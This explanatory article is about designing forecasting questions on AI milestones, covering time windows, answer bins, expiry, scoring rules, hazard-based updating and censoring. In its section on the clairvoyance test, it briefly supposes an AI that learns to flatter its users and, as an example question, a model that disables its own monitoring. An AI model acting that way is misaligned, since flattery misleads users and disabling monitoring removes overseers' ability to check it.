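# Designing forecasting questions about AI milestones: time windows, answer bins and expiry

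## The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question is a question about the future that is precise enough for people to assign probabilities to its possible answers, and for a referee to decide later which answer was right. Intelligence agencies, research institutes and amateurs use such questions to find out who forecasts well and to combine many people's judgments into one estimate. The subject can be almost anything with a public outcome, such as oil prices, elections, epidemics or the abilities of AI systems.

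Ordinary predictions mostly can't be checked this way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, and that forecasters whose predictions fail can always say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Vague words also mislead the people who have to act on them. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Kennedy allegedly took this to mean a higher probability.

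### Who runs the questions

Much of current practice goes back to forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project, runs a public forecasting site called GJ Open and sets out the rules in the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

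Metaculus, a platform started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a "community prediction". Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected forecasts for US policymakers. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and then moved to RAND. It has now ended, and RAND keeps the site as a read-only archive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which launched with Tetlock as its chief scientist, studies forecasting and how to make it useful for decisions.

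### From a loose question to a scoreable one

Two people could agree on every fact about the next ten years and still disagree about the answer to the question "Will AI soon do the work of a software engineer?"

First of all, it lacks an **event**, something that observably happens or does not. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives one for nearly the same idea. In a diagram of how AI might lead to rapid economic growth and then to catastrophe, the paper defines "AI is strong at software engineering" as a score above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming exercises with automatic tests, by 2030. The diagram was only an illustration, but its definition is a good start for a real question that somebody could have posted that spring.

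The next part is the **window**, the period in which the event must happen to count. "By 2030" is ambiguous because some readers will take the window to end on the first day of 2030 and others on the last. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021", in place of phrases like "in this century". The time zone also needs a rule. Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time unless the author chooses another, while GJ Open uses Pacific Time.

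A question's time window has a start as well as an end, and question writers forget the start more easily. Metaculus once ran a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The writer did not know that Facebook already had one, and Metaculus could not settle the question either way. Writers can easily make the same mistake with AI abilities, because a system may have passed the threshold before the question was written.

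The window also prevents forecasters from excusing a miss by saying they were merely early. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls an expert who predicted in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would go to war by 1997, with Crimea and the eastern provinces at stake. Much of this happened in 2014. The expert got a terrible score for the five-year window, which Tetlock concedes is a real complication, since the expert had seen something that most others missed.

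The author next chooses the **answer options**, which can be "yes" and "no" for now, and writes the **resolution criteria**, the test that decides between them. The criteria need to specify which score counts, because a dataset like APPS yields several. One can count problems solved completely or individual tests passed, and one can allow a single attempt or take the best of a hundred. A system might score above 70% on a lenient measure years before it does so on a strict one.

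The **resolution source** is the publication, dataset, person or panel used to decide a question's answer. Metaculus asks question authors to decide whether they want to forecast what the source will report or the underlying fact. "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about the announcement itself. A question about the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the temperature, so the author should name other sources in case NASA's data is unavailable. Such a **fallback rule** matters more the longer the question's time window. Without one, Metaculus administrators replace a defunct source with the nearest equivalent they can find.

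The last part is **expiry**, the moment when the window ends and an event that has not happened becomes a "no". With everything in place the question might read:

> Between April 1, 2022 and December 31, 2029 (UTC), will anyone publish a result in which an AI system solves more than 70% of the test problems in the APPS dataset? A problem counts as solved only if the system's first program passes every test. A public report by the system's developer or an outside tester is enough. If no such report appears in that period, the answer is No. If the dataset becomes unavailable, the administrators will use the closest equivalent. If there is none, they will annul the question.

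Annulling a question cancels it without scoring anyone. Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished annulment from an "Ambiguous" resolution. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question did not account for them, and resolve it as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts.

The finished question is much narrower than the loose one. Solving programming exercises is a small part of a software engineer's job, so a headline saying that AI "does the work of an engineer" would break Metaculus's rule that the headline must not claim more or less than the criteria. Karger and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, and recommend a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another. GJ Open leaves some of its questions looser, particularly on military operations, because one or two tightly specified scenarios could miss other ways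 an important event might happen. Looser questions give the referee more discretion and sometimes lead to disputes over settlement.

### Open, close and resolution dates

A platform also needs administrative dates, which are easy to confuse with the question's window. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* list three. Forecasting begins on the open date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages any change to the wording because people have already committed to forecasts. The close date is when forecasters can no longer update. The resolution date is when the question writer expects the outcome to be definitively known, and Metaculus describes it as often just a guess and not binding.

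The expiry is part of the question's wording and is separate from the opening, closing and resolution dates. In the example, forecasting might open on April 1, 2022 and close on December 31, 2029, when the window ends. The resolution date could be some weeks later, to give the administrators time to look for reports from the last days of December.

The right close date depends on the kind of event. If the outcome will be known at a set time, as with a scheduled data release, Metaculus wants the question to close immediately before it. If the timing is unknown but doesn't affect the outcome, as with the success of a rocket launch, the question can close retroactively, at a point before the launch. AI milestones are usually events that may or may not happen, and for these, forecasting should stay open until shortly before resolution. Metaculus used to recommend closing between half and two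 thirds of the way through, but dropped that advice when it changed its scoring.

Some forecasting questions are about whether an event will happen before a date, and others are about the state of affairs on that date. GJ Open words the first kind with "before" and the second with "as of". A "before" question generally closes as soon as the event occurs, whereas an "as of" question stays open to the end because the situation can still reverse. The wording can change the probability a lot. For example, a system could be much more likely to top a ranking at any time before New Year's Eve than to be top on the day itself.

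### Answer formats

The same milestone fits any of the common formats.

| Format | The APPS question in that format | What the forecaster gives |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Will anyone publish a score above 70% before January 1, 2030? | One probability |
| Date | When will someone first publish a score above 70%? | A probability distribution over dates |
| Number | What will be the highest published score on December 31, 2029? | A probability distribution over scores |
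| Ordered bins | Will the first score above 70% come before 2024, in 2024–2026, in 2027–2029, or later? | A probability for each bin, adding up to 100% |

Date and number questions need bounds. A vote share between 0 and 100% can have closed bounds, because nothing can fall outside them. If the author shows only the range from 30 to 70%, the bounds should be open, so that forecasters can place probability beyond them. A date question can also expire before the event happens. Metaculus asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, with March 29, 2022 as the upper bound. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date, without establishing when the launch would happen.

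When the answer bins are ordered, the question writer also has to decide whether forecasts that put probability on bins close to the correct one should score better than forecasts that put it on distant bins. GJ Open uses a special scoring rule that gives credit for closeness.

### Calibration and scores

The simplest way to judge a set of forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of twenty events is perfectly calibrated on them if fourteen happen. Tetlock and colleagues report that Good Judgment forecasters showed very little overconfidence, similar to weather forecasters. Calibration is not enough, though, because someone who answers 50% to every question in a set where half the events happen is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

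The **Brier score** takes account of both. For each answer, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. In GJ Open's example a forecaster says 70% and the event happens:

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.98. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Some writers count only the "yes" answer, which halves every score. Even specialists make mistakes with this. Mellers and colleagues write out the two-answer formula for a correct 60% forecast but print the result as 0.16 instead of 0.32. It helps to check which version each published score uses before comparing them.

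The **logarithmic score**, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that came true. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Raising a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier score, from 1.96 to just under 2, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. At 100%, the log score's penalty is infinite. Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events, so it prefers the log score, though it limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of score matters for AI milestones with short windows, where an honest forecast is often a few percent.

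Both scores are **proper**, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a reasonable-looking rule that isn't proper, in which your score is the probability you gave to the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and scores 0.72 on average. A forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 0% would average even more.

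A little algebra shows why the Brier score is immune. Let q be what the forecaster believes and p what he or she states. The expected score is

2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = 2[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

The second term in the last bracket does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q, so reporting a probability above or below q worsens the expected score. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which also peaks at p = q. On Metaculus's rescaled version of the log score, a forecaster who believes 80% can expect +28 points for reporting 80% and −34 for reporting 99%.

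A proper scoring rule can become improper if a platform handles dates carelessly. Platforms typically average a forecaster's score over the life of the question, and a milestone question can end early only with a "yes". Suppose a question runs for ten days, and the event will happen at the end of the first day or not at all, with a 50% chance of each. If the platform averages only over the days before resolution, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score when the answer is yes and a tenth of it when the answer is no. Under the log score, the forecaster then maximizes their expected score by forecasting 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, on that day, although they believe the probability is 50%. To prevent this, Metaculus includes the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero. This preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, though forecasters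 complain that they get few points for being right.

### The clairvoyance test

This arithmetic helps only if people can agree on what happened. A question passes Tetlock's clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what the question meant. The idea is older than the tournaments. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, describes a "clarity test" for making sure that people have clearly defined what they are talking about.

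Tetlock explained the test in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had complained that people kept asking him what year computers would reach human-level intelligence and got angry when he refused to answer. Brooks called the question ill-formed, and Tetlock agreed that it fails the test.

Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of an AI question that is hard to resolve. Its guidelines point out the difficulty of defining a goal and of telling one type of AI goal from another. Suppose a system that its developers trained to win at a video game starts hoarding ammunition. Hoarding could be a new goal or just a means to the goal they gave it. Similarly, if developers reward a system for pleasing its users and it learns to flatter them, it is unclear whether the developers supplied the flattery. Even a clairvoyant who knew every future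 output of every AI system, and the complete history of how each one came to be, would have no further fact to look up that would decide whether these cases count.

Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several that pass. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it proposes asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. For AI goals, one might ask whether a named laboratory will report that a model disabled its own monitoring during a specified test. Each substitute loses some of the original meaning, so someone has to judge whether the set captures enough of it.

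AI milestones pose a further difficulty that the clairvoyance test does not catch. A milestone is usually an ability, which, unlike an election result, can exist for months with no public sign. For the question to resolve "yes", somebody with access to the system has to choose to run the right test, under the right conditions, and publish the score before the window ends. The APPS question above passes the clairvoyance test easily because it concerns a published result, yet a clairvoyant could correctly answer "no" even if several systems could have scored 90% and nobody had checked. Metaculus warns that a question tilts toward "no" when finding the evidence takes substantial research. For AI, that research is often an experiment that nobody is obliged to run.

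## The arithmetic of time windows and expiry

The right answer to "Will X happen before date D?" depends on how likely X is and how much time is left. The time left shrinks every day, so a forecaster has to keep revising the forecast even when there is no news. A short formula gives the size of the revision, but it requires estimating when in the window X is most likely to happen, which is hard for AI milestones.

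### Updating when nothing has happened

Let F(t) be the probability a forecaster assigns, when the question opens, to the event happening by time t. F starts at 0 and never decreases. It may level off below 1, because the event might never happen.

At the opening, the forecast for deadline D is simply F(D). Suppose time t arrives and the event has not happened. Only the stretch from t to D is left, and the forecaster originally gave that stretch a probability of F(D) − F(t). The forecaster can also rule out every future in which the event came before t, so the remaining possibilities add up to 1 − F(t) instead of 1. The forecast at time t is therefore

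(F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Someone who gives an event a 25% chance of happening in the first half of the year and another 15% in the second half starts with a 40% forecast for the whole year. If the event hasn't happened by midyear, their forecast for the rest of the year should be 0.15/0.75, or 20%.

The same result looks simpler in terms of the **hazard rate**, the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Germán Rodríguez, in a textbook treatment, shows that if λ(x) is the hazard at time x, the probability of reaching time t without the event is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx). Putting this into the formula turns the forecast into

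1 − exp(−∫ₜᴰ λ(x) dx)

so only the hazard between now and the deadline matters.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, where each day multiplies the chance that the event still hasn't happened by the same factor. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) gives the example of a 10% forecast that there will be a shooting conflict in the South China Sea by September 30. On July 1 there are 91 days left, and the chance of no conflict in that time is 0.9. On September 15 there are 15 days left, and the chance of no conflict is 0.9^(15/91), or 0.983. A forecaster who said 10% on July 1 and has learned nothing since should therefore say 1.7% on September 15. If they still say 10%, they are assuming a much higher daily hazard, which would give a 47% risk over 91 days.

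Few people believe that real hazards are constant. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a framework for detecting inside information in prediction market prices, uses a constant hazard to model how the price of a deadline contract should drift without news, but describes this as a deliberately weak baseline. It suggests the Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall steadily, as a refinement. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) found that the timing in markets on regulatory decisions fell into two clusters. A constant hazard fitted neither cluster because it averaged over both. The paper proposes treating announcements and formal decisions as separate categories.

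### When most of the risk comes late

Two forecasters who give an event the same 30% chance may need to update very differently as time passes without it. *Decay Functions*, a post on forecasting methods, contrasts a 30% chance spread evenly over two years with a 30% chance concentrated in the final month. The table shows the probability each forecaster should give if the event still hasn't happened, and adds an intermediate case in which the hazard doubles every four months.

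| Months elapsed | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles every four months | All the risk in the final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| 12 | 16% | 27% | 30% |
| 18 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 23 | 1.5% | 6% | 30% |

AI milestones usually resemble the doubling case more than the constant one. A system that solves 40% of the problems in a test is unlikely to be followed next week by one that solves 70%, but each generation of models gets closer to the threshold. The doubling time here is only an illustration, but under it, a forecaster who follows the rule of thumb and lets the probability decay at a constant rate would be at 16% after a year, when their own beliefs imply 27%.

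The forecast never rises in any of these columns, and no other choice of F would make it rise. With a fixed deadline, the forecast stays flat or falls as time passes unless news gives the forecaster a reason to raise it.

AI milestones often produce news before the deadline, because people can watch the score approach the threshold. Suppose the best score on a test is 40% in January and the threshold is 70%. A forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to be fast, with a system passing in November, or slow, with none passing this year, so the forecast of a pass this year starts at 50%. Neither path has a pass before November, so the lack of one until then is uninformative, but the June score is informative. If it is 58%, the forecaster might go up to 80%, and if it is 48%, down to 20%. When those two scores are equally likely, the two forecasts average 50%, the same as the starting forecast.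 A forecast can therefore rationally rise as its deadline approaches, and someone who expects forecasts on all deadline questions to fall would mistake the rise for a failure to update.

The fact that a milestone has not yet happened can be evidence about the hazard. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which Epoch AI explains in a guide, treats each calendar year as one trial at building artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a constant but unknown chance of success. It estimates that chance with a generalization of Laplace's rule of succession. In the rule's simplest form, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2), so the estimated hazard falls with each year of failure, to 8% after ten years and under 5% after twenty. This is a sensible starting point for someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived, but for a milestone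 with a published score, it leaves out the score, which is the most useful evidence.

### Four ways to set the window

The question writer can choose how the forecast changes as time passes. One example is the forecaster from the table whose hazard doubles every four months. If the two years begin on January 1, 2027, and the milestone has still not happened at the later dates, the same beliefs produce quite different numbers under four designs.

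| Design | Window | At opening | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Before January 1, 2029 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Two future dates | July 1 to December 31, 2028 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Rolling question | The next six months | 1% | 8% | 21% |
| Deadline series | Before July 2027, January 2028, July 2028 and January 2029 | 1%, 4%, 12%, 30% | 8%, 27% for the last two | 21% for the last |

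The numbers meet at 21% after 18 months because every row is then about the same half-year.

A fixed deadline suits a decision tied to a date, such as a budget or a law that takes effect in 2029, but it is a poor gauge of whether a risk is growing. The forecaster in the table believes that the risk per month is rising steeply, yet their answers fall as the deadline approaches. Answers from several people are also awkward to combine, because someone who last updated in March was forecasting a longer period than someone who updated in September.

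A window between two future dates makes forecasts comparable. Foretell asked whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel between September 1, 2021 and February 28, 2022, and stopped taking forecasts on August 31, before the window opened. Every forecast covered the same six months, so Foretell could average them directly and compare the result with an earlier or later half-year. But to follow the risk over time, it had to keep issuing new versions of the question, and by August 2021 it was on the fourth version.

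Time windows create another difficulty when the event can happen only once. Ships can come under fire in any number of half-years, but the first score above 70% happens in just one. If a system reaches that score in May 2028, a question about the second half of 2028 has to resolve "no", even though the milestone came early. A low forecast could therefore come from someone who expects the milestone long after the window or from someone who expects it before the window opens. The writer can avoid this by asking whether the milestone will have happened by the end of the window, which makes it a deadline question again, or by annulling the question if the milestone comes early. With annulment, the forecast is the probability that the milestone happens in this half-year, given that it has not happened before.

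### A rolling question, step by step

Foretell's answer to the constant reissuing was the "rolling risk" format, which RAND later inherited with the platform. There is one permanent question, such as whether Chinese forces will fire on another country's vessel "in the next six months", and forecasters give a single probability. The six months always begin with the following calendar month. When a month ends, the window moves forward by one. (Foretell introduced a similar rolling format for numerical series at the same time.)

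Suppose the question opens in month 1. Forecasts from that month cover months 2 to 7. If nothing happens, the platform resolves them as "no" at the end of month 7 and scores them. At the end of month 8 it does the same with the forecasts from month 2, which covered months 3 to 8.

Now suppose a ship comes under fire in the middle of month 9. Forecasts from months 3 to 8 all resolve "yes" because their windows include month 9, and the platform scores them together. The window for month 3, for example, covers months 4 to 9. Forecasts from months 1 and 2 stay "no". Forecasts from month 9 cover months 10 to 15, so the incident doesn't count for them.

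A forecaster who said 10% every month would get a Brier score of 0.02 for each of months 1 and 2, and 1.62 for each of months 3 to 8. The average is 1.22, which looks terrible, but six of the eight scores come from one incident. Overlapping windows can produce many scores from few events, so anyone who judges forecasters by these scores should check how many events they cover.

For AI, the main advantage of the rolling format is that the forecast rises and falls with the risk. The forecaster in the table goes from 1% to 21% in a year and a half, and a policymaker looking at the chart would see the risk growing. However, the format was designed for a "continually present feature of the world", and a milestone no longer fits that description once it has been reached. A rolling question about a milestone therefore needs a rule for what happens then. The simplest is to resolve the forecasts whose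 windows include the day it was reached, annul those whose windows begin later, and open a new question with a higher threshold.

### Reading a deadline series

A deadline series gets around the choice of a single date by using several. On the prediction market Polymarket, the question "US strikes Iran by...?" had 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, 2026, each with its own contract. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports the prices on February 21, a week before the strike:

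| Deadline | Price | Probability added since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 0.20 | 20% by February 28 |
| March 31 | 0.63 | 43% in March |
| December 31 | 0.75 | 12% from April to December |
| No strike by December 31 | | 25% |

Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability that the event happens between those two dates. The last price is the probability that it happens by the final date. Dividing an earlier price by the last one gives the probability that the event happens by the earlier date, given that it happens by the final date. For example, traders' prices implied a probability of 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, that a strike would come by February 28 if one came by the end of the year.

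Someone who saw only the December price of 0.75 might have assumed a roughly constant hazard over ten months. The full series implies a hazard of about 2.5% a day in March and 0.14% a day from April on. If March had ended without the event, traders who learned nothing else should have cut the December price from 75% to 32%, because the formula gives (0.75 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.32.

The answers in a series can contradict each other. An event that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028, so the probability for 2028 must be at least as high. If somebody says 30% for 2027 and 25% for 2028, their answers imply a probability of minus 5% that the event happens during 2028. If these were market prices, a trader could buy "yes by 2028" for 25 cents and "no by 2027" for 70 cents. At least one of the two contracts pays a dollar, and both do if the event happens during 2028,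 so the trader makes at least 5 cents, ignoring fees.

The probability of reaching a milestone can't fall as the deadline moves later, but the steps between deadlines may grow, shrink or jump. For example, someone who expects a particular model release to settle the question could coherently answer 5%, 40% and 41% for three successive deadlines. Similarly, a score above 90% can't be more likely by a given date than a score above 70% on the same test.

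Platforms don't necessarily enforce any of this. Metaculus lets authors put related questions on one page as a "question group", but scores each question independently and doesn't require forecasters to answer all of them. The medians will be in the right order if everybody answers every deadline coherently, but they can cross without anyone contradicting themselves if different people answer different deadlines. Readers should therefore check how many forecasters the deadlines have in common before drawing conclusions from a small difference. The questions' wording also has to be identical except for the date. Otherwise, the difference between two answers reflects a change in the event as well as the change in deadline.

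### Expiry and the surplus of yeses

A milestone question can resolve "yes" on any day of its window, but "no" only when the window expires. The questions resolved so far are therefore not a fair sample of those a platform has posed.

A hypothetical platform opens 100 questions at the start of every month. Each has a one-year window and a 24% chance of resolving "yes", spread evenly at 2 percentage points a month. After 12 months, the first 100 questions have all resolved, with 24 yeses and 76 noes. Of the 1,100 questions opened later, 132 have already resolved "yes" and the rest are still open. The platform's resolved questions now include 156 yeses out of 232, or 67%.

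| Time since launch | Resolved "yes" | Resolved in total | Share of yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 156 | 232 | 67% |
| 18 months | 300 | 832 | 36% |
| 24 months | 444 | 1,432 | 31% |

The share falls toward 24% but doesn't reach it as long as new questions keep opening. A forecaster who said 24% every time was exactly right, but at 18 months the events appear to happen 1.5 times as often as predicted. The same distortion would affect a review of ten-year AI milestone questions after three years. The review would include many milestones that came early and none that failed to come, so AI would appear to be progressing faster than forecast even if the forecasts were perfect.

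The bias can also give away answers. Researchers often test AI forecasting systems on questions whose outcomes they already know. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. In one published dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, they found that at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, it was at least 10%.

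The direction depends on the wording. Paleka and colleagues also give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve "no" at any time but "yes" only in 2026. A question on whether a benchmark will remain unsolved until 2030 works the same way and would produce a surplus of noes.

As a remedy, they recommend including a question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the evaluation. In the imaginary platform, this means dropping all questions whose year is not yet up, including those that have already resolved "yes", and the share of yeses immediately falls to 24%. This makes the sample smaller, and for long-range AI questions there may be no sample at all for years.

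### Scoring a date that has not come

Questions about when something will happen have a similar problem. If an AI milestone has not happened by the last date on the scale, the answer is what statisticians call **censored**, meaning we know only that it lies beyond that date.

Leaving such cases out and scoring only the forecasts whose events have happened can favour forecasters who expect events too soon. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show this with a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, with an average of six months, and invented forecasters of known quality. One had excellent information and used it correctly, while another had the same information but expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those cases alone, the forecaster who expected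 failures too soon got the better score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better), because the sample included only products that failed early.

A proper score has to include the products that survived. One that does so, for a last date τ and an event at time t, is

∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

where 1{s ≥ t} is 1 if the event has happened by date s and 0 if it has not. Inside the integral is the Brier score, counting only the "yes" answer, for a deadline question with deadline s. The formula amounts to a deadline series with a deadline at every moment up to τ, and it never needs to know when the event finally happens. With τ at six months, the simulated forecasters came out in the right order, 0.232 for the accurate one and 0.275 for the one who was too early.

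There is also a logarithmic version. If the event happens before τ, the penalty depends on the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date. If it doesn't, the penalty is −ln(1 − F(τ)), which is 0.51 for a forecaster who put 60% beyond the last date and 2.30 for one who put 10% there. Metaculus scores dates beyond an open bound on the same principle, as if the question had been whether the event would come after the last date. How the forecaster would have distributed the probability beyond that date doesn't affect the score.

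Taggart and colleagues show that the choice of last date can change which forecaster scores best. In their simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when τ was six months, but lost when τ was twelve months. An interim ranking on a question about the 2030s therefore covers only the years that have passed, and may not hold for later ones. Taggart and colleagues also prove that an average date can't be properly scored with censored data, whereas a median or any other percentile can. Survey designers who want to score forecasts before every milestone has happened should ask for the date by which respondents see a 50% chance, not the "expected" date.

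Censoring also affects hazard estimates based on past questions. *Empirical Evaluation* fitted its rates only to markets that had resolved "yes", and in one group of fast-moving geopolitical events, the median event happened within three days of the market's creation. A rate fitted this way describes only how quickly events happen when they do occur, so it is far too high as a forecast for a new market. Suppose ten markets each run for 100 days, and the event happens in two of them, on days 5 and 15. Using only those two markets gives an average of ten days, which suggests a hazard of 10% a day. The correct estimate for a constant hazard divides the number of events by the total days on which one could have happened across all ten markets, which gives 2/(5 + 15 + 8 × 100), or about 0.24% a day.

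### Questions that end early

When a question resolves "yes" early, the platform has to decide which forecasts still count. GJ Open uses the date the event happened, not the date the media reported it, and scores only forecasts made up to the day before the event. If the news comes out a week late, forecasts from that week don't count. This **retroactive closing** stops people from collecting points by entering 99% after the fact. AI results can stay inside a company for months, so a question about the achievement itself might close retroactively by half a year, while a question about its publication avoids this problem.

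The trouble starts if the days after the event also drop out of the average. The previous section showed with a ten-day question how this can push an honest 50% up to 91%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove the general point for the scoring rule GJ Open used. Let q be the probability that the event happens by the end of an early period, after which it can no longer happen, and let w be that period's share of the question's full length. Under their one-sided Brier score, an early forecast of p then has an expected penalty of

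q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)wp²

which is smallest when p = q/(q + (1 − q)w). In their example there is a 10% chance of a "yes" within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and ends in a "no". The best report in the first two weeks is 74%.

This could easily happen with an AI milestone, for example if a laboratory is about to release a model with a 10% chance of passing the threshold and no other contender is in sight for the rest of the year. The distortion is smaller if the risk is spread out. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 25% chance on each of four days, for which the honest forecasts are 68%, 58%, 44% and 25%. Reporting 75%, 65%, 35% and 20% instead improves the expected score only from 0.193 to 0.182. At the other extreme, for a 1% chance concentrated in the first day of a two-year question, they give the best report as 99.86%. That is an arithmetical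 slip, but the correct result from the formula, 88%, is still far above the true 1%.

IARPA's forecasting tournament, which supplied much of the field's evidence, had this flaw. Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe the scoring in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Teams forecast every day until the event happened or the deadline passed. IARPA averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then averaged the results across questions, so that long questions would not dominate. One day of a question that ended after a week therefore counted as much as 26 days of one that lasted half a year, and when a question resolved "yes" early, each day it had been open counted for more.

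Good Judgment Inc told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the rule may have given too much credit to "extremizing", the practice of moving a combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%, which helped the Good Judgment Project win. They guess the effect was small. The project's lead over its rivals was much larger than the gains from exaggeration in the pair's examples, so it would probably have won anyway, but the finding about exactly how much extremizing worked best is less certain.

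Sempere and Lawsen recommend the fix that Metaculus already uses, which is to keep the days after an early "yes" in the average. For the same reason, Metaculus ignores clauses that call for retroactive closing when the timing of the event affects the outcome. Timing always affects the outcome of milestone questions, since a later date gives the event more time to happen.

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters may not care about a penalty that is years away. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top forecaster on Foretell who was considering whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A "yes" would soon earn the forecaster a lot of points, while a "no" could only come years later, when they would probably have stopped caring about their Foretell score.

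## How answer bins and ranges are scored

Most questions about AI progress have ordered answers, such as dates or test scores. If a question writer divides the range into bins and applies the ordinary Brier score, the order doesn't affect the score, because the Brier score compares forecast and outcome one bin at a time.

Suppose a question asks for the best published score on a test at the end of next year. Two people make the forecasts below, and the best score turns out to be 72%.

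| Forecaster | Below 40% | 40% to under 55% | 55% to under 70% | 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

A and B get the same score, even though A was nearly right and B was far off. Both gave 10% to the correct bin, and their other three probabilities are the same numbers in a different order, so each forecast's squared errors add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.22. The usual rule gives no credit for "near-misses", as GJ Open puts it, so missing by a rounding error scores as badly as missing by an order of magnitude.

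### The ordered rule

GJ Open addresses this by turning the bins into a series of yes/no questions. *ordinal brier scoring*, by the GitHub user swiftsam (2014), is a short program that does this, based on the test plan for IARPA's tournament. For each edge between two bins, the program adds up the forecaster's probabilities below and above the edge and computes an ordinary Brier score for that pair. It then averages the scores over all the edges.

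| Edge | A's probability below it | A's Brier score | B's probability below it | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0.02 | 60% | 0.72 |
| 55% | 30% | 0.18 | 80% | 1.28 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.62 | 90% | 1.62 |
| Average | | 0.61 | | 1.21 |

A now does twice as well as B. In general, with M bins, let Fₖ be the probability a forecaster gives to bin k and everything below it, and let Dₖ be 1 if the outcome fell in that part of the range and 0 if it did not. The score is

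2/(M − 1) × Σ (Fₖ − Dₖ)², summed over k = 1 to M − 1

The 2 is there because the Brier score counts both sides of each split. Merkle and Hartman count only one side, which would give A 0.30 and B 0.60. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, defines the **ranked probability score** as the sum alone, which gives A 0.91 and B 1.81. All three versions rank forecasters identically on a single question, but the plain sum can rank them differently over a set of questions because it gives more weight to questions with more bins.

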